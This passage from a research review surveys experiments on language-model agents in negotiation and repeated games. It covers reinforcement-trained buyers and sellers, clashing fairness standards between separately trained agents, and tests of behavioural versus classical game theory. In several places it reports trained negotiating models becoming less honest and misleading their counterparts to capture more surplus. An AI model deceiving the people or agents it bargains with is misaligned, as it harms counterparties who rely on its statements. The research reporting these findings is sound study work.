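| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

The researchers suggest that the uninformed side makes an extreme opening offer and the informed side concedes towards it. One sentence in their methods defines the two unequal conditions the other way round, which would make the result agree with theory. But both the prompts they gave the models and the instructions for the model that judged the conversations fit the reading in the table.

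Taking most of the surplus usually requires a credible threat to walk away. The models reached a deal in at least 97.5 per cent of negotiations in every condition, so they seldom carried one out. They also tried to mislead each other. The judge, another language model, rated the informed side's honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies and 2 means keeping quiet without misleading anyone.

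#### Training one side

The researchers next trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They used GRPO and a variant called CISPO, which limits updates differently. The model's reward was its share of the surplus, with zero for no deal and a negative reward for trading at a loss.

Training only the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 per cent of the surplus when the buyer was the informed side. Training only the seller raised it by 35 per cent with GRPO and 47 per cent with CISPO when the seller was the informed side. The trained side also became less honest, according to the judge.

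In the CISPO case, the average deal left the untrained buyer worse off than no deal. The average price exceeded the buyer's limit by 2.5 per cent of the surplus, which would be a price of about $2.03 if the seller's limit were $1 and the buyer's were $2. Before the seller was trained, the same buyer kept 63 per cent of the surplus. The price is never higher than the buyer's bid, so the buyer must have bid above its limit in any deal where it lost money.

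The buyer accepted deals that even a purely selfish player would refuse, which is the opposite of rejecting an unfair offer. However, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points, so many of the seller's demands failed.

#### Training both sides

In joint self-play, the same model learned both roles by playing against itself. Although the rules treat buyers and sellers alike, prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions and the pair closed fewer deals. With CISPO, in negotiations where only the buyer knew both limits, the seller gained an average of 15 per cent of the surplus and the buyer lost 22 per cent.

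Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that self-play lowered total welfare by up to 0.14 of the surplus, but in their appendix that figure is for the jointly trained model selling to an untrained buyer. When the trained model played both roles, the largest loss was about 0.08.

The additional failed deals seem to result more from sellers asking too much than from buyers learning to resist unfair prices. Prices rose, and the judge rated the jointly trained buyers as more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit. In one negotiation over salt, the trained seller opened at $7.00 and the trained buyer at $5.50. In the next round they agreed on $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The untrained model had settled the same case at $5.84.

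### Practising against a partner that doesn't learn

Several other studies train one negotiator against a fixed model. The fixed model can react within a conversation, so the learner may get a better price by holding out. But the fixed model doesn't learn from one negotiation to the next, however many times the learner walks away. These studies therefore show what a learner can get from a given partner, but they don't show how two learners change each other.

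Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, provide the clearest evidence about refusals. They first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had played against itself. Then they trained the models with GRPO against a fixed GPT-4.1. In half of the test negotiations, no price could benefit both sides.

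Imitation made most of the models more selective. Against GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter seller originally closed 97 per cent of the deals that could benefit both sides, but only 49 per cent after imitation. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 99 per cent and returned the seller's share of the surplus in completed deals to about 40 per cent.

The smaller seller showed the same reversal in cases where any deal would have been a mistake for one side. It made losing deals in 4 per cent of these cases at first and in 0.5 per cent after imitation, but reinforcement learning brought the rate back to 4 per cent. Against o3-mini, a partner it had not trained with, the final rate was 6.5 per cent.

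Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The part that measured bargaining success was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so it gave the model little incentive to distinguish between them. Closing a deal, however, might earn something.

This explains why the larger seller stopped refusing. After imitation it averaged at most about a third of the available surplus, counting failed deals as zero, and after reinforcement learning it averaged 40 per cent. It explains the smaller buyer's behaviour less well. After imitation, that buyer closed about 70 per cent of the possible deals with GPT-4.1 and got 41 per cent of the surplus in each, or 28 per cent overall. After reinforcement learning it got 20 per cent per deal, so it would have earned less even if it had closed every one. Reinforcement learning therefore removed some selectivity that had been profitable.

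A penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model didn't prevent this, and neither did a small reward for not accepting an offer worse than one the model had already turned down.

#### When refusing has a value

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a reward that does distinguish a bad deal from no deal. Their buyer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, got zero for walking away and −1 for offering more than its budget. A good deal earned it up to 1, depending on how much of the surplus it kept. The seller was a fixed copy of the same model, and the program blocked it from selling below cost.

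The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. The seller then kept walking away, and the buyer later learned to concede enough to close deals. Later in training, the buyer became aggressive again but kept the conversation going for longer, and about 90 per cent of possible deals still went through. It exceeded its budget in 10.35 per cent of tests before training and 0.10 per cent afterwards.

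The trained buyer also gained by risking more failed deals. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had not met in training, it closed 75 per cent of the possible deals, compared with 91 per cent when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. But the trained buyer's average reward was more than twice as high, at 0.41 against 0.18.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more willing to reject offers, at least when rejecting increases its reward. This willingness had nothing to do with fairness. The buyer kept 84 per cent of the surplus in its deals with the default seller, a split that most human responders in the seller's position would probably consider insulting.

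In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model to sell to fixed buyers under contracts with seven to ten terms. The worst contract earned the seller 0 and the best earned 1, but failing to agree earned −0.3, so a seller could gain by holding out for a while but never by letting the negotiation fail.

With the same training settings for every size, the seller's average gain rose from almost nothing for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. For the two largest models, the buyer's loss was about nine-tenths of the seller's gain, so training mostly changed how the two sides divided the value. With a higher learning rate, about half of the seller's gain came at the buyer's expense, and the two sides together did better. Tabacof and Joglekar did not train any buyers, so it is unknown whether buyers that were also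 learning would have started to resist.

### Rewarding agreement

Some developers may want models that settle disagreements instead of winning them. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Qwen3-14B opposing values and had them discuss moral and practical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a therapist learns that an innocent person is in prison for a client's crime. One agent argues for confidentiality and the other for justice.

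A language model scored the final answer from 0 to 5 on how well it served a broad ideal of helping people and AI systems act effectively. If the agents failed to agree within seven turns, the reward was zero. During each update, one copy learned while the other stayed frozen. The frozen copy always matched the latest version, so the learner's partner changed along with it.

Agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent during training, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. An agent earns reward for defending its own side only if this improves the joint answer, so giving in early can be a good strategy, but the same habit would make a buyer or seller easy to exploit.

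### Preserved, eroded or rebuilt?

The results depend less on whether the partner learns than on what the models earn by refusing.

| Study | Partner during training | Reward for no deal | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues, independent learning | learning copy | players cannot refuse | cooperation disappeared |
| Piche and colleagues, Advantage Alignment | current and past copies | players cannot refuse | agents withdrew cooperation from greedy partners |
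| Miceli-Barone and colleagues, one side trained | fixed | 0, better than a loss | trained side got better prices; one seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues, self-play | learning copy | 0, better than a loss | fewer deals, mostly higher prices |
| Bergemann and colleagues | fixed | 0, the same as a loss | selectivity from imitation mostly disappeared |
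| Liu and colleagues | fixed | 0, better than a loss | buyer almost stopped exceeding its budget |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | fixed | −0.3, worse than any deal | larger sellers gained, partly or mostly at the buyer's expense |
| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | updated copy | 0, out of a possible 5 | faster and more frequent agreement |

Reinforcement learning can make a model less willing to reject offers, as it did for Bergemann and colleagues' larger seller, and it can restore that willingness when walking away earns more than the deal on offer. People also reject offers that are better than nothing, so neither result shows human-like rejection. When a model's reward is its own payoff, GRPO should gradually remove such refusals, unless holding out brings a better offer later in the same negotiation.

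The prediction is less certain for a model trained only on haggling, which may rarely involve a final offer that is unfair but still profitable. As with the simpler learners, a habit of refusing such offers could survive because the model seldom meets them in training, or it could disappear as a side effect of training on other situations.

None of these studies measured this directly. Measuring it would be fairly easy, since Piche and colleagues and Miceli-Barone and colleagues have both released their code. A researcher could give a model the same low ultimatum offers before and after training, disguise the game, and make clear that there will be no further rounds. To separate the effect of a learning partner from that of the reward, she would also need to train another copy of the model with the same reward against a fixed partner.

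## What happens when separately trained agents have learned different fair splits?

Two agents that both refuse unfair splits can end up with nothing if they learned different standards of fairness. Self-play does not reveal this problem, because each agent bargains only with copies of itself, which share its standard.

Most of the games so far divide money or points that are worth the same to both players, so an even split is the obvious fair one. The choice is harder when the players value things differently. Suppose two agents divide a pile of goods that is worth 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. Their payoffs, *u*₁ and *u*₂, are proportional to the share of the pile each gets, and both are zero without a deal. Every split that uses up the pile then satisfies *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ = 2. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing among these splits.

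| Bargaining solution | Rule | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 1's share of the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | 1 | 0.5 | one half |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | gains in proportion to the most each could get | 1 | 0.5 | one half |
| Egalitarian | equal gains | 2/3 | 2/3 | one third |
| Utilitarian | largest sum of gains | 2 | 0 | everything |

The Nash solution maximizes the product *u*₁*u*₂. Substituting 2 − 2*u*₂ for *u*₁ gives 2*u*₂(1 − *u*₂), which is largest when *u*₂ is 0.5. With equal gains, both agents get the same amount *u*, so *u* + 2*u* = 2 and each gets 2/3.

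Suppose agent 1 learned to insist on its Nash payoff of 1, and agent 2 learned to insist on its equal-gains payoff of 2/3. Agent 1 wants half of the pile and agent 2 wants two-thirds, so they can't both get what they want. If neither gives way, both get zero. Agent 1 could have had 2/3 by accepting equal gains, and agent 2 could have had 0.5 by accepting the Nash split. A purely self-interested agent would take either of these as a final offer, so the loss comes from the agents' willingness to refuse.

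Whether the agents clash also depends on which agent holds which standard. If agent 1 asked for equal gains and agent 2 for the Nash split, agent 1 would want a third of the pile and agent 2 would want half. They could agree at once, with a sixth left over.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the same risk for games with many equilibria. If each player picks an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, the combined result may be neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone.

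### Why the standards differ

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov, Clifton and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with learning agents. They compared the bargaining solutions by their formal properties, and each lacks at least one property that the others have.

If we doubled all of agent 2's utilities, the Nash solution would still give each agent half of the pile, because it ignores the scale of each agent's utility. The equal-gains solution would reduce agent 2's share from two-thirds to half, so it makes sense only if the two agents' utilities are comparable. But it guarantees that neither agent loses when the available outcomes improve, which the Nash solution does not.

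The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution matches the Nash solution in this example, but not in general. Suppose agent 2 could use only half of the pile. The Nash split would stay the same, because this limit rules out only options that were not the Nash split. But the most agent 2 could get would fall from 1 to 0.5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give agent 1 two-thirds of the pile.

If a game treats both players identically and they can toss a shared coin where necessary, every impartial standard of fairness leads to the same symmetric outcome. Reasonable standards lead to different outcomes only in asymmetric games.

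### Pairing agents that trained apart

Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, in which agents play the partners they trained with, with cross-play, in which they meet agents from other training runs. Two of the four games they used, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, each agent has its own colour. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Both therefore do best by leaving each other's coins alone.

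The other two games offer several ways to cooperate. In a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to attend the same concert but may prefer different composers. In the asymmetric version, they get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. These payoffs lie on the same line as the splits of the pile, with every number multiplied by three. Bach gives the larger sum, while the players gain equally from Stravinsky. If they use a shared coin toss to pick the concert, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the Nash solution.

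In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, the players must step on some coins together to pick them up, and these joint coins benefit one player more than the other. Each player can pick up other coins alone. The players earn the most in total if they always take the joint coins, but a standard that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a coin alone.

The researchers used two learning methods. An agent using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) takes into account how its own changes will affect what its partner learns next. The other method is a form of tit-for-tat. An agent using it learns one policy that maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare and another that minimises its partner's reward, and it switches to the second when the partner departs from the cooperative policy. The designers built in this punishment. It is costly in the bargaining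 Coin Game, where an agent can punish by not taking its own coins, so that neither player collects anything.

In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play when they had the same standard of fairness and much worse when they had different ones. The table shows the tit-for-tat agents' results in the bargaining Coin Game. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means complete failure to cooperate.

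| One player's standard | Other player: largest sum | Other player: penalises inequality | Other player: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which standard. The pile example may explain the gap. If the disadvantaged player follows the standard that penalises inequality, it takes coins alone, and a partner that wants the largest sum treats this as cheating. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners that were only following another impartial standard. If the players swap standards, the disadvantaged player doesn't take the extra coins that its partner would have allowed, so the partner has nothing to punish.

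The researchers chose the tit-for-tat agents' standards, so those results show what happens when standards differ, not how often training makes them differ. LOLA provides some evidence of how often that happens, because its agents weren't given a standard. In Bach or Stravinsky, separate LOLA runs settled on different concerts, much as the Q-learners described earlier settled on different splits, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate when paired. In the bargaining Coin Game, however, most LOLA runs ended close to the egalitarian outcome, and pairing agents from runs that differed slightly did little additional harm.

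### Accepting more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept a set of standards. If an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard from the set, it picks again at random from the set instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour that fits none of the standards. In Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. Two agents that each choose at random between the same two standards, and choose again after every mismatch, lose one round on average before they match.

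In the bargaining Coin Game, the worst score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the player that penalised inequality became flexible, and to 0.91 when only its partner did.

But a flexible agent ends up following whatever standard a stubborn partner uses. The table gives approximate long-run payoffs per round in the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, ignoring the few rounds lost at the start. Agent 1 prefers Bach and agent 2 prefers Stravinsky.

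| | Agent 2 insists | Agent 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insists | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| Agent 1 is flexible | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

Each developer would like its own agent to insist on its own split and the other agent to be flexible. If both developers build insistent agents, both agents get nothing. An overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk compares such incompatible commitments to a game of Chicken in which neither player backs down. Making agents flexible therefore shifts part of the bargaining problem to the developers, who have to decide whose agent will give way.

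Stastny and colleagues also prove that agents can't avoid this trade-off altogether. Suppose each standard is a Nash equilibrium. In the pile example, agent 1 then can't get more than 2/3 from a partner that follows equal gains, because otherwise agent 1 would do better by departing from equal gains. For the same reason, agent 2 can't get more than 1/2 from a partner that follows the Nash solution. Even in the best case, a sixth of the pile is wasted. Agents that do better than this against each other must be open to exploitation.

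The outcome can be much worse if both agents punish. Stastny and colleagues describe policies like grim trigger, in which an agent responds to any departure from its standard by permanently holding down its partner's payoff. Agents with such policies cooperate perfectly when they share a standard, but when their standards differ, each treats the other as a violator and punishes it forever.

### Language models from different developers

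Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* contains the largest set of pairings between models from different developers. He had 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, play one another and themselves in 38 games, with five trials for each pairing. He tested nine stronger models only against fixed strategies, usually once per condition.

Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that usually cooperated did so less when paired with ones that usually defected. Cooperation also changed between generations from the same developer, falling from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rising from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent in Google's Flash models. Two agents that cooperate well could therefore stop doing so after one developer updates its model.

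Some models also rarely cooperated after a partner defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated, but only 0.3 per cent of the time after its partner defected. If two such models differed on what counted as cooperation, they might never resume cooperating after the first misunderstanding. But these models withdrew cooperation rather than giving up some of their own payoff to punish, and most of the games had an obvious cooperative choice, so the results are weak evidence about competing standards of fairness.

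Bach or Stravinsky, which older papers call Battle of the Sexes, is a closer test. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023 preprint) found that GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option instead. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated game and GPT-4o did moderately well, but Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

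Communication doesn't always help agents coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages between models improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce it in Battle of the Sexes. The Battle of the Sexes results varied a good deal with the language of the prompt and came from fewer runs. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, reports that models coordinate better when the prompt has them think about the other player's move before choosing their own.

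### Predicting play between populations

A theory can fit the agents in one population perfectly and still fail when they meet agents from another. Suppose one group of agents always reaches the Nash split of the pile and another always reaches equal gains. An analyst who studied either group alone would find a simple rule that predicted every deal. Either rule would also predict a deal when agent 1 comes from the Nash group and agent 2 from the equal-gains group, but those two agents would fail to agree.

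More data from the same games might not reveal the problem. If both groups trained only on dividing money that was worth the same to both players, both would split it evenly. The analyst might conclude that they shared a norm, even though they would divide goods differently when one player valued them more. She would need to test each group on such asymmetric games and then pair agents from different groups.

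*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) sets up a related test for bargaining and negotiation. It trains predictors on games between 13 language models that all received the same system prompts, then applies them to agents that differ mainly in their scaffolding, the instructions and software around the model. The predictors also get a few games played by each new agent. These games should be especially useful when agents have different standards of fairness, because even one refused offer can rule out some standards the agent might be following.

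### Could shared data align the standards?

Language models might avoid many of these clashes because they learn from much of the same human writing. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that many agents will also be copies or near-copies of one another, since different people can use the same software to act for them.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for shared conventions. It tested more than 20 models on questions where players succeed by giving the same answer without communicating. Players can do this by choosing an answer that stands out to everyone, called a focal point. Different models often agreed with each other as well as people did. Models from the same family agreed more, because their answers varied less.

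On one of the two sets of questions, however, people clearly did better than the models when trying to match each other. The models tended to choose central options where people relied on cultural knowledge. When asked for the most culturally relevant answer, the models did as well as people or better. More reasoning didn't help, and long reasoning sometimes ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a shuffled list.

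Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with conflicting interests. Two players separately assign each disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the disk's new owner receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. A natural convention is to give each disk to the nearer player. When the researchers matched GPT-OSS-120B with recorded human choices, the model averaged 28.5 points and the people averaged 32.0. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the model averaged about the same, but the people averaged only 18.8. The larger model seems to have followed the human convention closely enough to avoid most disputes.

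Affonso's bargaining results also offer some support. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, however cooperative they were in other games. Two average demands from that range almost always add up to no more than the total. But individual demands could still have clashed, and the averages combine several games. In one of those games, the players were given different values for the items, and the averages don't show which standard of fairness the models followed.

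This evidence is strongest for even splits and other solutions that stand out. It is much weaker for cases like the pile, where dividing the goods in half and giving each side an equal gain are both natural answers. Human writing contains arguments for both, so two models that learn from it may still favor different ones, particularly if their developers then train them differently.

Developers could also agree on a standard in advance, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview suggests, but they would still need to find out what each agent values. Stastny and colleagues assumed that agents know each other's rewards. Without that knowledge, an agent can gain a larger share under equal gains by hiding how much it wants something. If agent 2 claimed that the whole pile was worth only 0.5 to it, it would get 80 per cent of the pile under equal gains instead of two-thirds. This lie would not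 change the Nash split, although agent 2 could still get more by exaggerating what it would have without a deal.

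## Which predicts these agents better, classical or behavioural game theory?

Neither theory clearly predicts these agents better so far. Most of the tests use language models that have never trained against each other, and their play often matches neither human behaviour nor the equilibrium. For agents that did train together, knowing how they learned may help predict their play more than either theory.

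### What a fair contest needs

Behavioural models usually include the classical player as a special case. If *a* and *b* are zero, for example, Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse player cares only about her own payoff. If an analyst chooses the parameters after seeing the data, the behavioural model will therefore fit at least as well as the classical one. To learn which predicts better, she has to fix both predictions in advance and test them on new games.

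She also needs to score the whole distribution of choices, not just the average. Suppose two groups of responders both refuse half of all low offers. In one group, every agent refuses half the time, while in the other, half of the agents always refuse and the rest never do. A proposer that can learn about its partner should treat the two groups differently, even though their averages match.

A standard score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities a theory gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. Taken literally, classical theory gives a refusal a probability of zero, so a single refusal would make its score minus infinity. A fairer test allows for a small rate of slips, also fixed in advance. If responders refuse three low offers out of ten, a theory that predicted a 27 per cent refusal rate scores −6.1, while classical theory with a 1 per cent slip rate scores −13.9.

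With language models, the wording of the task matters too. *BehaviorBench* (2026) distinguishes simulating a human subject from making one's own decisions. A model might accurately imitate a student's choices when asked to, but bargain differently for its own reward.

The analyst should also test behavioural theory twice, once with parameters estimated from people and once with parameters estimated from other agents. If only the version fitted to agents predicts well, behavioural theory is still useful, but the agents are not human-like in the sense Clifton had in mind.

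### Errors and limited reasoning

Inequity aversion changes what players want. Other behavioural models leave their wants alone and assume that they choose imperfectly.

In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. The usual version is the logit formula, in which the probability of choosing action *j* is

*P*(*j*) = exp(*λU*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*λU*(*i*)).

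The sum covers all the player's actions. *U*(*j*) is the expected payoff from action *j*, given how the other players behave, errors included. The precision *λ* sets how strongly payoffs guide choices. At *λ* = 0 the player chooses at random, and as *λ* grows she gets closer to always picking the best action.

Level-k models limit how far players reason about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and may choose at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy version, each player instead expects the others to be a mixture of all the levels below her own. The share of the population at level *k* is τ^*k* e^(−τ)/*k*!, where τ is the average level.

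The four-unit ultimatum game shows how much these models' predictions differ. A selfish responder who makes no errors accepts the offer of 1. If both players make logit errors with *λ* = 1, the responder chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 and refuses with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or 27 per cent. A low offer then earns the proposer 3 × 0.73 = 2.19 on average, slightly more than the 2 from a fair offer, so proposers make low offers about 55 per cent of the time.

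In a cognitive hierarchy with *τ* = 1.5, 22 per cent of players are at level 0 and choose at random. Level-1 proposers expect half of their low offers to fail, so they offer 2. Higher-level proposers expect at least 80 per cent of low offers to succeed, so they offer 1. All responders above level 0 accept.

An inequity-averse responder with *a* = 1 gets a utility of 1 − 2 = −1 from accepting and 0 from refusing, so she always refuses unless her choices are also subject to logit errors. In every row below, the proposer cares only about his own units.

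| Theory | Responders who refuse 1 | Proposers who offer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (subgame perfect) | 0% | 100% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, *τ* = 1.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Logit errors, *λ* = 1 | 27% | 55% |
| Logit errors, *λ* = 1, responder with *a* = 1 | 73% | 23% |
| No errors, responder with *a* = 1 | 100% | 0% |

An experimenter couldn't tell logit errors from a cognitive hierarchy by looking only at the offers. Refusals are more informative because a selfish responder with logit errors never refuses a positive offer more than half the time, whatever the value of *λ*. A higher refusal rate would rule out such errors as the whole explanation.

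A refusal rate that falls as offers rise is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because logit errors can produce the same pattern. If the responder could also refuse the offer of 2, logit errors at *λ* = 1 would make her refuse it 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the offer of 1. Changing the stakes helps to separate errors from fairness. If every unit were worth twice as much, refusals of the offer of 1 due to logit errors would drop from 27 to 12 per cent, while an inequity-averse responder who made no errors would refuse as often as before.

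### Guessing what others will guess

Researchers often measure levels of reasoning with a game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and one who expects 22 picks 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the equilibrium. In an experiment that Nagel published in 1995, people picked about 37 on average.

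Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, tested five language models on 16 versions of the game taken from earlier experiments with people. Each model answered 50 times per version. In the version based on Nagel's experiment, the models' average answers ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini.

All five guessed closer to the equilibrium than people did, but the equilibrium can be a poor choice against people who don't play it. Two-thirds of the human average is 24.5, so a guess of 22 would have come much closer to winning than a guess near 0.

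The models also adjusted to the opponents described in the prompt. In the two-player game, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22.6 against a first-year economics student and 5.5 against someone from a conference audience. Adjusting to the opponent makes sense in most versions of the game, but not with two players, because the lower number is always closer to two-thirds of the average. Picking 0 can therefore never lose, whoever the opponent is. Against the student, the five models averaged between 19 and 26, while people had averaged 36.

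Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations, and it found none that explained why 0 is the safe choice. But their conclusion that all the models failed to play the dominant strategy is stronger than the data support. Against the conference audience, Llama's answers averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 4.35, which is what 48 answers of 0 and two of 22 would give. Llama therefore apparently chose 0 almost every time, even without explaining why.

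The prompts told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, which mixes playing the game with simulating a person. A matching average can also mislead. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 38.7 in Nagel's version, closer to the human average than any of the five main models, while the Llama model with 405 billion parameters averaged 17.7. The small model may have matched people because it reasoned very little.

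A level of reasoning measured in one game may not carry over to another. Alekseenko and colleagues mention work by Gao and colleagues in which language models seemed less sophisticated than people in a different game, where players request sums of money. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates depth of reasoning in three games to check whether it varies between them. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that reasoning models can solve games with a clear analytical answer but struggle when they have to infer what the other player is thinking.

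### Cooperation that doesn't decay

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft from June, compared whole distributions of choices. Teo tested 360 combinations of settings on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game described earlier.

Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24. The models' distributions were also far from the human one. Teo measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap, and it averaged 0.40 to 0.52 depending on model size.

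The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings, which control how random its answers are. Teo concludes that such models are static level-k players, which retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and don't revise it during play.

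Level-k reasoning doesn't explain all of these results. In the public goods game, a player always earns more by keeping tokens, so every selfish player from level 1 upwards contributes nothing. Something besides limited reasoning must explain why the models contributed. In the beauty contest, the largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which isn't one of the usual level-k guesses of 50, 33 and 22. 44.44 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the top of the range.

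The lack of decay also doesn't show that the agents ignored one another. Suppose each of four identical agents contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they all start at 8, they contribute 8.8 in the next round, then 9.3, and gradually approach 10. Contributions rise even though the agents respond to each other in every round. Teo found a response of about this size in a separate test, where the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the others gave. People who cooperate conditionally give 0.5 to 0.7 more.

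Adding a punishment stage did not make models of any size more cooperative. Final-round contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, whereas Teo puts the effect in people at an increase of about 12 tokens. Smaller models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) tended to punish higher contributors more, while the largest targeted lower contributors. These patterns changed considerably with the wording. The program also counted unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so the models may have punished more than the results show.

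A forecast based on the usual human result would have been badly wrong about the effect of punishment. Classical theory correctly predicts that the option to punish won't raise contributions in a game with a known end, but it wrongly predicts that nobody contributes in the last round. Without punishment, the models still gave 8 to 16 of their 20 tokens.

### Who defects in the last round?

Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* appears to contradict Teo, because some of its 25 models stopped cooperating exactly when the game ended. The table gives cooperation rates in ten-round games whose length the players knew.

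| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

According to Affonso, people usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more often than that, and Gemini 3 Pro less often.

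Teo suggests that models may need more than 32 billion parameters to reason backwards from the end. Size could be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9. Affonso thinks the model may value cooperation for its own sake, though he can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to such choices.

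The experiments also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Teo's agents played a public goods game with copies of themselves, while Affonso's figures combine ten games, and his strongest models played only against scripted opponents. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run the same models in the same game with the same partners.

Backward induction doesn't predict Gemini 3 Pro's play either, since it predicts defection in every round. But that play may still have been a good reply to some of the opponents. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating until the last round and then defecting gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting.

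Classical theory can accommodate this pattern. Affonso cites Kreps and colleagues, who showed in 1982 that selfish players may cooperate until near the end if they aren't sure that the other player is selfish. But this counts as a successful prediction only if an analyst assumed that uncertainty before seeing the results.

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2 per cent of the time) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3 per cent). This fits neither the human tendency to return cooperation nor, according to Affonso, any known equilibrium strategy.

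### Auctions, and models fitted game by game

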